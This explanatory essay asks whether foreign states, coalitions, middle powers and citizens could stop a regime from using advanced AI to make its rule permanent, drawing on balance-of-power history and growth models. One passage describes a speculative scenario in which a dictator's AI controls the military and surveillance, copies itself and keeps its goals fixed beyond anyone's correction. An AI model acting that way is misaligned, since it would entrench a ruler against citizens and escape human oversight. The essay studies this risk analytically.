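# Whether Defensive Technology and Resistance Could Stop a State from Entrenching Its Rule with Advanced AI

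## What entrenchment would require and how resistance enters the odds

A regime is entrenched when neither outsiders, nor its own citizens, nor the death of its leader can end its rule. No government has achieved this, though some rulers have tried hard. Some researchers now think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make it possible, because a ruler might use AI for much of the watching, fighting and administering that has always needed large numbers of people, any of whom could refuse. The few people who have estimated the probability of entrenchment have given low figures, at least one of them partly because he expects rival states and citizens to resist.

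Entrenchment can mean two different outcomes, which writers often conflate. External domination means that one state gains control over the others. Internal entrenchment means that a regime makes its rule permanent within its own borders. A state that tries to dominate the world faces resistance from foreign governments that stand to lose their independence, some of which have nuclear weapons and AI programmes of their own. If a regime seeks only to keep power at home, resistance comes mainly from its own citizens, officials and soldiers. Foreign governments may dislike such a regime, but they have often tolerated one for a long time. The Kim family, for example, has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years.

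Stephen Clare discusses both outcomes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on. He suggests that a regime entrenching itself inside one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, because autocracies are already common and this route requires no conquest. The regime could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it.

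### How such regimes have ended

Clare defines totalitarian regimes as autocracies that force the whole population into complete subservience to the state. He identifies three forces that have brought them down: defeat from outside, resistance from within, and failed succession, where a regime loosens or collapses once an oppressive leader is gone.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia. But the economist Bryan Caplan points out in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home as dictator, and would probably have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao were far less expansionist, and both died in office. Outside defeat has therefore often ended regimes that attack other states, but rarely those that stay at home. This record is mildly reassuring about external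 domination, but less so about internal entrenchment.

Resistance from within has done better than one might expect, at least against dictatorships in general. In *After Putin*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years left office after the Cold War. Death in office accounted for 31% of cases, popular revolt for 24% and coups for 10%. In the individual cases they examined, the leaders who died in office had inner circles that agreed on using force. Protests seem to succeed when insiders decline to protect the leader. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan ordered violence against the Andijan protests of 2005, his security services obeyed, and he ruled until his death. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had already lost several loyalists and faced an army mutiny by the time protests forced him out in 2014.

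Caplan doubts that revolt poses much of a threat to a truly totalitarian state. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. There have been so few totalitarian regimes that it is hard to know how far evidence from other dictatorships applies to them.

Caplan argues that succession did the most to weaken the Soviet and Chinese regimes. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union fell apart. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Each time, the regime was vulnerable because the ruling party contained closet sceptics, who Caplan thinks lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer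 and happier. A regime can shut out that knowledge by isolating itself, but it then stops borrowing ideas and falls behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

A dictator's death in office usually doesn't end the regime within a year, but the process that Caplan describes took nearly four decades in the Soviet Union. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. The risk also accumulates with each succession. If each death in office has a 13% chance of ending the regime, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving ten such deaths is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 25%. The two researchers wrote for Good Authority, a political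 science site, that leaders who die in office have ruled for 16 years on average. At that rate, ten successions would take roughly 160 years.

Leadership changes of all kinds, including forced ones, end regimes more often than leaders' deaths alone do. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covered 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. At that rate, only about 5% of regimes would survive five changes. These estimates are crude, since the risk surely varies from one regime to another, but they give some idea of what permanent rule would require. A ruling group that wants to last for centuries has to make succession less risky, even if it can usually survive the death of any one leader.

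The fall of a regime often leaves autocracy in place, so citizens can defeat one regime's attempt to entrench itself and still live under another dictator. Fewer than a quarter of the leadership changes that Geddes and her co-authors counted brought democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied leaders who had ruled for twenty years or more and found that a year after their exit, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases, a new autocracy in 31% and a democracy in 24%.

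### What AI might change

These writers mostly worry about AI that does not exist yet. They tend to have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, or systems far more capable than that.

By late 2026 AI systems can do substantial pieces of skilled work under human direction. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced what it calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Anthropic, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings. AI agents did less well in a more independent test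 by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which gave them unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Progress is quick, but it is still doubtful how much of it amounts to independent judgement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Clare thinks a state with much better AI than its rivals might gain one. It could conquer them or threaten them until they complied, then watch the rest of the world for any technology that endangered its position. External domination requires such an advantage more or less by definition, but to entrench itself internally, a regime need only be strong enough to control its own people and deter other states from attacking.

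A regime could use AI surveillance and lie detection against its own people to find the organisers of a movement before it forms. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers, who have sometimes refused orders. Rose Hadshar argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that once machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings will no longer be effective, because people will have no valuable labour to withhold and no force worth fearing.

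Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to prolong a totalitarian state, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a nation in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worried more about technology that could keep a leader alive indefinitely or expose sceptics within the party, as brain scans might. If he is right, reliable lie detection would do much more than street cameras to keep such a state in power.

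AI might also let a ruler avoid the need for a successor. Clare imagines a dictator who directs an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after his death and gives it control of the military, the surveillance apparatus and the state's cyber defences. The system could copy itself, move to new hardware as the old wore out, and use error correction to keep its goals from drifting. This is the most speculative of his suggestions and perhaps the most important, since every ruler eventually dies. It would require an AI that reliably does what the dictator wants. Hadshar notes that would-be usurpers might hold back for fear that the AI would turn on them.

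Clare allows that new technology could also help people share information and support a resistance movement.

### Putting numbers on it

Clare turns these considerations into a rough calculation for the next century or so. He gives a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible. He gives another 25% that some leader or group then tries it, and 5% that whoever tries gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds. Multiplying the three:

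0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. The last factor is low, Clare says, partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

That factor also has the most room to move. Each of the 25% figures could rise at most fourfold, whereas the 5% could rise twentyfold. Holding the first two fixed and changing only the third gives:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 5% (Clare's figure) | 0.3% |
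| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.1% |

These are all guesses, and Clare openly says he is unsure of his own. The table shows how much the estimated risk depends on the assumption about resistance, but it isn't evidence for 20% or 50%. Someone who agreed with Clare about the technology and rulers' ambitions, but gave an attempt a 50% chance of success, would estimate the risk to be ten times as high as he does.

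The 5% estimate fits external domination better than internal entrenchment because it covers both gaining a decisive advantage over rivals and then locking in one's rule. A regime that wants to control only its own country can skip the first step, so its chances are presumably higher than 5%, perhaps much higher. Clare lists the permanent loss of one country among the possible outcomes but gives no separate figure for it.

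Relying on resistance that nobody has yet organised is also somewhat circular. Clare says that people might work on the problem partly to ensure that the resistance materialises. If everybody left the matter to others because the figure is only 0.3%, the figure would no longer be right. He grants that a large part of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, could count as effort against a totalitarian superpower, but he thinks hardly any of the institutions involved are considering these particular routes.

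Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration through AI among the world's most pressing problems. That sounds much more alarming than Clare's 0.3% estimate, but it does not correct the estimate, because she gives no comparable overall probability and considers companies as well as states.

Caplan considered a longer period and a more extreme outcome. He put the probability at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and 25% if it falls to one. Since 5% is a fifth of 25%, these estimates imply that he gave a single world state at most about a one in five chance.

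In Caplan's argument, independent countries can put pressure on a regime without fighting it. Their existence shows the regime's elite that a better way of life is available, and they overtake a regime that shuts them out. This pressure needs no alliance or plan, and it reaches even regimes that never leave their own borders. Caplan therefore worries about world government, and about the risk that a totalitarian faction might capture global institutions that states had set up for good reasons. AI could weaken his argument, though. If a regime's machines could do its research, it might close its borders without falling behind, and 0.1% would then look too low.

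### Where opinions divide

Views about resistance fall roughly into three camps. Some expect other states to arm or ally against any state that neared dominance, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Others think the power of a state leading in AI might grow too fast for anyone else to resist it. Still others put their hopes in technology that protects people without concentrating power, an approach the technologist Vitalik Buterin calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc.

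Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals could detect a dangerous AI programme and disable it in time, and whether nuclear weapons would still protect weaker states if rivals could not. These questions mainly concern one state's domination of others. Whether a ruler could entrench their power at home depends more on whether they would still need the cooperation of citizens and soldiers, and on whether defensive tools help the weak more than the strong. The camps also disagree about how far anyone could trust a leading state's promise not to use its lead, and whether that state could make the promise binding.

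## The view that other states would combine against it

Clare expects the rest of the world to resist a totalitarian superpower. Such a state would be bad for everyone outside it, he writes for 80,000 Hours, so most other countries have a strong incentive to work against it. If a state came close to dominating the world, all other governments would share an enemy. Together, they would usually have more resources than that state. The United States, for example, has the world's largest economy but produces only about a quarter of the world's output. To rule the world, a state would have to defeat, frighten or buy off nearly all of the others, while they would only have to avoid losing.

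### Balancing against power and against threats

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No government stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own survival, and a much stronger neighbour is dangerous whatever its current intentions. Waltz expected weaker states to respond by building up their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions (internal balancing), and by forming alliances (external balancing). He thought this pattern so reliable that he said "success leads to failure" in international politics, a remark Randall Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994).

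Stephen Walt revised the theory in 1987, arguing that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well its forces suit attack, and how aggressive it seems. Walt's balance-of-threat theory helps explain why Canada doesn't arm against the United States, and why no great alliance formed against the Americans after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also suggests that a state leading in AI might provoke little opposition if it seemed friendly, lay across an ocean and spent its money on data centres, although its intentions could change once its lead was secure.

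For other states to stop a bid for dominance built on AI, five things need to be true:

1. They have a motive to resist.
2. They notice the danger in time.
3. They have the means to do something about it.
4. They can act before the lead becomes decisive.
5. Enough of them contribute, instead of free riding, which means leaving others to bear the cost.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Clare gives an attempt a 95% chance of failing, but counts technical obstacles and resistance at home as well as foreign resistance. For foreign resistance alone to produce that figure, each premise would need a probability of about 99%. The premises aren't in fact independent, since states that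 see a danger clearly are more likely to make sacrifices to stop it. Still, anyone who relies heavily on foreign resistance needs to be very confident about every premise.

### How often coalitions have formed and held

The best evidence for Waltz comes from modern Europe. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied alliances over five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against Europe's leading power. No state dominated the continent for long.

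Even in Europe, the coalitions tended to come late. Austria and Prussia had lost earlier wars against Napoleon, and both sent troops to join his invasion of Russia in 1812. The other great powers did not fight him together until 1813. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and supplied him with raw materials until he invaded. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. The two strongest members of the coalition that beat Hitler therefore joined only after an Axis power attacked them. They still had time to win, because conquering a continent takes years and a large country can lose several campaigns and recover.

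Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, asked whether states in other international systems behaved as they did in Europe's. Scholars had developed the theory from European evidence, so more European cases could not show whether it applied elsewhere. The nine researchers wrote eight case studies, which range from the Assyrian empire of the ninth century BCE to East Asia in the nineteenth century CE and include Persia and the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas between 1400 and 1800.

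Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain the design in a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*. They separate the outcome of a contest from what states did during it. For the outcome, they ask whether power stayed divided among two or more great states or ended up with a hegemon, a state that effectively controls the foreign policy of others. For the process, they ask whether states facing a potential hegemon allied against it, armed themselves or copied its methods. They count an action as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A king who allied with that state to take revenge on a neighbour was helping it, even if he called his policy balancing.

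In these cases, one state repeatedly achieved hegemony. Kaufman and his co-editors point out that looking at outcomes alone would have refuted the theory, so they looked for signs that states had tried to balance but been overwhelmed. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the findings were inconsistent with any theory that state systems tend towards balance.

Efforts to resist one power sometimes helped another expand. Around 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum, alarmed by Philip V of Macedon, asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Philip, and within sixty years it ruled Greece. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, emphasises that an expanding state can divide its opponents by offering some of them rewards for standing aside, and by bribing officials or playing factions against one another inside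 the rest.

Free riding makes such tactics easier. Suppose twenty similar states face one leader, and each would lose something worth 100 if the leader prevailed. A state that joins the resistance gives up 10 and raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Its own expected gain from joining is only 2 (2% of 100), so it stays out. Yet the twenty states together would have an expected gain of 40 from its joining, four times what it would give up.

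The problem eases when states have more to lose. If each state in this invented example stood to lose 1,000 instead of 100, joining would be worth 20 to it and all of them would join. Permanent subjection is about as large a loss as a government can suffer, so free riding may be less of an obstacle here than in ordinary alliances, at least for states that are large enough to affect the outcome and believe the loss is coming. Very small states would still have little reason to join.

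Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that some states ally with a rising power because they hope to share in its gains. He later used the term "underbalancing" for a state's failure to respond adequately to a dangerous rival, which he traced to domestic politics. A government is slow to arm or form alliances when its leaders disagree about the danger, when its society is divided, or when it fears that it will lose power over the necessary sacrifices. His best-known examples are Britain and France in the 1930s. An AI lead seems especially likely to produce underbalancing, because even experts disagree about how much it would matter.

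Levy and Thompson found another exception among naval powers. States have balanced much less often against the leading naval power than against strong land powers in Europe. As power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and alliances with the leader became larger and more frequent. They argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A country that leads in AI by selling services to the rest of the world would be rather like a sea power, at least until it used its lead for something else, and other states might prefer to be its customers and allies.

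Ancient empires are an uncertain guide to the present. People attached to a local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, and Kaufman and colleagues cite an argument that nationalism and the norm of self-determination helped to break up Europe's colonial empires. Several of today's weaker states also have nuclear weapons. But the balance of power in Europe was repeatedly restored by outside powers, above all Russia and the United States, and today's system covers the whole planet, so no outside powers remain to intervene. Empires have also grown larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to administer them, and AI could greatly improve administration.

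In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and thought they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. He allowed that a weak version of the theory might be salvageable. The historical record is consistent with the modest claim that threats of domination make resistance more likely but don't make it likely to come in time.

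### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the closest modern precedent for a sudden lead in a powerful technology. It lasted from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Some people wanted the United States to exploit its four-year monopoly on atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government never issued such an ultimatum, partly for practical reasons. It had perhaps a dozen bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating so large a country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American voters also wanted their soldiers home, and their leaders had little desire to rule the world. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority,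 but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than US intelligence expected. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, unaware that the Soviets had already tested one. Spies had passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and Soviet scientists copied it.

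This is good evidence for Waltz on motive and means. The Soviet government saw the danger, put great resources into matching the weapon and succeeded without a coalition, so free riding was hardly an obstacle. Most western European governments instead joined the United States in NATO in April 1949, while the Americans still had the world's only nuclear weapons. Much as Walt would expect, these governments feared the Soviet army more than American bombers.

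The Soviet Union's success in building its own atomic bomb is much weaker evidence that rivals can defeat a bid for domination, because the United States never made such a bid and did not stop the Soviet project. If the United States had had hundreds of bombs in 1946 and a government bent on conquest, it might have ended that project before it produced a weapon. Owning an atomic bomb also did not make American physicists much faster at inventing the next weapon, whereas an AI system that could do AI research might help its owner pull further ahead.

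### Seeing an AI lead and matching it

States respond mainly to existing military forces, though they also consider wealth and population that a rival could turn into forces later, according to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on rivalry among three great powers. An AI lead would probably also start as potential military power. Foreign governments can see data centres being built, but they have much more difficulty telling what the models inside can do, especially if the developer has not released them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that it is mainly the companies building the models that understand their strengths and weaknesses. Even the leading state's own government may therefore learn of a breakthrough late.

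Other states also have to believe that the lead would matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If that is right, America's main rival is not yet acting as though it would lose its independence by coming second. It may have judged the risk correctly, or it may be underbalancing, meaning that it is doing too little about a real threat. The same paper warns that an American race could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, so even resistance that came in time could be extremely dangerous.

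The premise about means looks weaker for AI than for economies as a whole. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked processors that companies use to train and run AI models. China had about 15% and everyone else roughly 10%, so all other countries combined had a third as much as the United States. The shares may have changed since, and processors are not the only resource that matters. Rivals could also try to sabotage the leader's programme or fall back on nuclear deterrence. But a coalition trying to build equally good AI would have started well behind, even with China in it.

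Beyond some point, a larger lead probably also produces less opposition. *Unrest Assured*, an article on how a world with one superpower behaves, recounts Wohlforth's 1999 argument. He thought the American lead was too large for any state to challenge for many decades, and that other states therefore had reasons to cooperate. If he was right, opposition is most likely when the leader is strong enough to frighten other states but still weak enough for them to beat.

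That period could be short with AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of forecasters who expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to neutralise its rivals' defences quickly and easily. The Soviet Union had copied the American atomic bomb by 1949, but copying is of little use if it takes four years and the leader can neutralise its rivals' defences after one. Whether a lead could grow that fast depends more on AI research and economic growth than on alliances.

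In some of the forecasts that Amadori and his co-authors collected, the leading state also offers terms to its rivals. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, once it is clear that the United States will win, it promises China and others not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of advanced AI, in exchange for limits on who may build it. His aim is to avoid a last-ditch war. A leading state with worse intentions could make the same offer to split a coalition, and a state that expects to lose might well accept.

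### What middle powers could withhold

Countries other than the United States and China have reasons to worry about dominance by either of them. Many writers call these countries middle powers, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have never agreed on a definition. Segal's list includes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Each hopes to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in some part of the AI industry, such as chips, energy or talent.

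Proposals for a middle-power coalition vary in ambition. In January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together because a country negotiating alone with a great power is in a weak position. A coalition might pool money and computing power to build its own advanced AI, or it might withhold supplies that the leaders in AI need until they accept limits on what they build.

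Withholding supplies seems more promising, because middle powers control several stages of chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce most of the fast memory that AI processors use, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of some of the specialised chemicals. A coalition would therefore need only a few members, which makes free riding easier to manage. But those members would bear the cost and any retaliation.

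Those countries mostly depend on the United States for their security. Their leverage has so far served the leading AI power. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China after pressure from Washington. ASML also relies on American components. Taiwan and South Korea probably would not cut off the state that protects them unless they came to fear it more than they fear China or North Korea. The same countries could act against China with American support, but they already withhold their best equipment from it, and Chinese firms are working on replacements.

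An embargo also works slowly, because it doesn't affect chips the leading state already owns. It could limit the growth of a lead over several years but would be nearly useless against one that became decisive within months. Middle powers would have to use their leverage early, when the danger was still easy to doubt. Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI development still requires enormous resources and AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

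Middle powers might do better to exchange their leverage for a say in an agreement between the two leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop any country, including those two, from advancing AI towards superintelligence. The two would be the first members of its executive council, and states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join later. The council would have few members so that it could respond quickly. The Netherlands might earn a seat under such a scheme, but most countries would not, and members would still have to trust the United States and China to police each other.

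### Regimes that stay within their borders

Other states have much less reason to resist a regime that wants only to control its own population. To remove it, they would have to spend money, lose soldiers and perhaps fight a wider war, while the people who would gain most live under the regime and cannot vote in the intervening countries.

North Korea is the obvious test of this view. American-led forces crossed into the North in 1950 and nearly destroyed the regime before China intervened, but they were responding to its invasion of South Korea. No foreign government has tried to overthrow the Kims by force since the 1953 armistice. During the 1990s famine, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, other countries sent food. A United Nations inquiry found in 2014 that the regime was committing crimes against humanity, but the Security Council did not refer its leaders to the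 International Criminal Court. The heaviest international sanctions followed nuclear and missile tests, which threatened people outside the country.

Weak motives explain only part of this restraint. North Korea has long had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China, and more recently nuclear weapons, so even a government that cared deeply about North Koreans would have had good reason to fear the consequences of attacking. We can't tell from this case how much of the restraint came from indifference and how much from fear, but either would be enough to keep other states from intervening against a regime trying to entrench itself at home.

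The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in under four years, starting in 1975, and no foreign government stepped in to stop the killing. Vietnam did overthrow the regime in January 1979, but it invaded after the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided its territory and killed thousands of Vietnamese villagers. It also wanted a friendly government next door in place of one allied with China.

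Other states then did some balancing, but against Vietnam. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, and China, Thailand and the United States backed a Cambodian opposition whose strongest fighting force was the Khmer Rouge. The fallen regime kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. These governments worried more about the spread of Vietnamese and Soviet influence than about who ruled Cambodians.

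Foreign governments sometimes act on behalf of another country's people. NATO intervened in Libya in 2011 with a mandate to protect civilians, and Muammar Gaddafi fell within months. But Gaddafi already faced an armed rebellion that NATO could support from the air, and he had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A regime with good enough surveillance might never face such a rebellion, and other rulers have presumably noticed that Gaddafi fell after he disarmed.

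Some states also help equip repressive regimes. A few years before NATO attacked Gaddafi's government, the French company Amesys sold it a system for monitoring internet traffic. Israel has licensed exports of Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Chinese companies sell camera and facial-recognition systems to many autocracies. The sellers earn revenue, and their governments may gain influence or intelligence. Export controls could slow this trade if all the main suppliers joined, but free riding is a problem here too. A government that blocks a sale gives up the income at once, and the regime may buy from somebody else.

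## The view that a lead in AI could outrun resistance

The coalitions that beat Napoleon and Hitler formed late and still had years to win. Some writers think the rivals of a state leading in AI would have only months. They mostly accept that other governments would want to resist, but worry that the leader would already be too strong by the time those governments saw the danger and agreed on what to do.

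### A lead measured in months

Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing the leading AI project's head start over its nearest follower with the time an AI would take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technological races, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik, for example, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the Americans did. If an AI needed only days or weeks to pass far beyond human ability, a lead of that length would almost certainly let the leading project finish before anyone else began. If it needed decades, several projects would probably get there together, so the argument depends on extraordinarily fast progress.

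In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. A company could then run millions of copies, which he thinks might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argues that at that speed a lead of months could decide a war, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence. He compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were a generation ahead of Iraq's and it lost a few hundred soldiers while killing tens of thousands.

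If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. But the follower's research would speed up too, six months later. If the leader had run out of easy improvements by then, the follower would soon catch up. The leader would therefore have to use its temporary lead to gain a more durable advantage, perhaps by disabling its rival's data centres or building a much stronger army. The weakest part of the argument is the step from better designs to better forces, because weapons need factories, materials and testing. The Gulf War coalition, for example, had spent decades building its equipment.

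### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

Tom Davidson describes a more peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until the rest of the world was economically insignificant, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The coalitions of European history usually reacted to an invasion. In this case, other governments would only see a country getting richer, probably while their own countries did too.

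Economies have recently grown at a roughly exponential rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative size never changes. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's and would stay that way. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on more workers, because the workers would be machines, and those workers would produce more output to spend. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with a simple equation:

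Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling of output then takes half as long as the one before. When t reaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator is zero and output is infinite. No real economy could get there, so the equation can only describe the period before this blow-up. A country that starts out larger has an earlier blow-up date.

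Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with each other, one producing 60 units and the other 40. If the larger bloc starts out growing at 5% a year, its output will blow up in 20 years.

| Time elapsed | Share of time to blow-up | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10 years |
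| 10 years | 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% | 5 years |
| 18 years | 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% | 1 year |
| 19.8 years | 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 5 weeks |

The larger bloc's share rises by seven percentage points in the first ten years, which would hardly cause panic abroad, but by about twelve points in the last 22 months. The smaller bloc also gets almost three times richer over the whole period, so its voters might see little to complain about until it was too late.

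The example depends on unprecedented growth. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of world output. He thinks doubling in weeks may eventually be possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One common reason for doubt is that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. For example, a factory that robots could build in a week may still wait a year for a grid connection. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, although he was considering tools much like those available then, not AGI.

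Davidson estimates that machines and buildings would double about once a year soon after AGI. If one of two equal blocs grew at that rate for seven months while the other stood still, it would end up with about 60 percent of their combined machines and buildings. A lead of months could therefore produce an imbalance that accelerating growth would then widen, though the lead would not be decisive by itself.

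### Trade, supply chains and copying

The two blocs in the example don't trade, but real countries do, and countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with each other, the rest of the world would be the larger bloc. Under the same equation, the American share of world output would fall from 25% to under 5% by the time the rest of the world was 90% of the way to its blow-up. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

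Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark through its lead in AI. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison supports his argument only partly, because Britain started from a tiny share and even at its peak produced only about a tenth of world output. An alliance would have a much easier task, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half. China might also pass the mark, especially if advanced AI turned out to require a huge industrial build-up.

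A country that led in AI would still depend on foreign suppliers. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace the company's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If the cut were equal, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or use its strong bargaining position to get a trade deal that let it keep extending its lead. A temporary loss may seem minor when output doubles every year.

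But there is no reason the cut would have to be equal. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any machine it helped to improve, or wait a few months and work with the leader's nearest rival. The middle powers' leverage would be most valuable during this period, if their governments and companies were willing to use it.

The problem that worries Davidson most is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, leaks or theft. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made such models easier to reproduce, because it included a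 graph showing that performance improved as the model spent more computing power on an answer.

Davidson also expects much of the new physical technology to be built outside the leading country. Suppose American AI systems can design excellent robots, but most of the world's factories, machines and skilled manual workers are elsewhere. An American company could make a lot of money by having its AI instruct workers in a German factory. The robots would then be in Germany, and could build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the contract, the Germans might keep most of the profit. To prevent such deals, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history, and those companies might lose the business to Chinese competitors.

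Copying may be too slow to help if AI has enormously sped up the leader's research. If human engineers need two years to take apart a foreign machine and build their own version, while the leader's AI makes progress at 100 times the normal pace, the copy will be long out of date by the time it is finished. However, rivals with good AI of their own would copy faster, and it should be easier to design something from an example than from scratch. The usefulness of copying therefore depends heavily on whether followers have AI systems nearly as good as the leader's.

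A trading bloc would have one more reason to hesitate. If countries with 51% of world output outgrew the other 49%, the richer half of the bloc could later do the same to the poorer half. Countries that saw this coming might prefer a rule that no country gets left behind. Davidson doubts this worry would stop them. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. A single country wouldn't have the problem, because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

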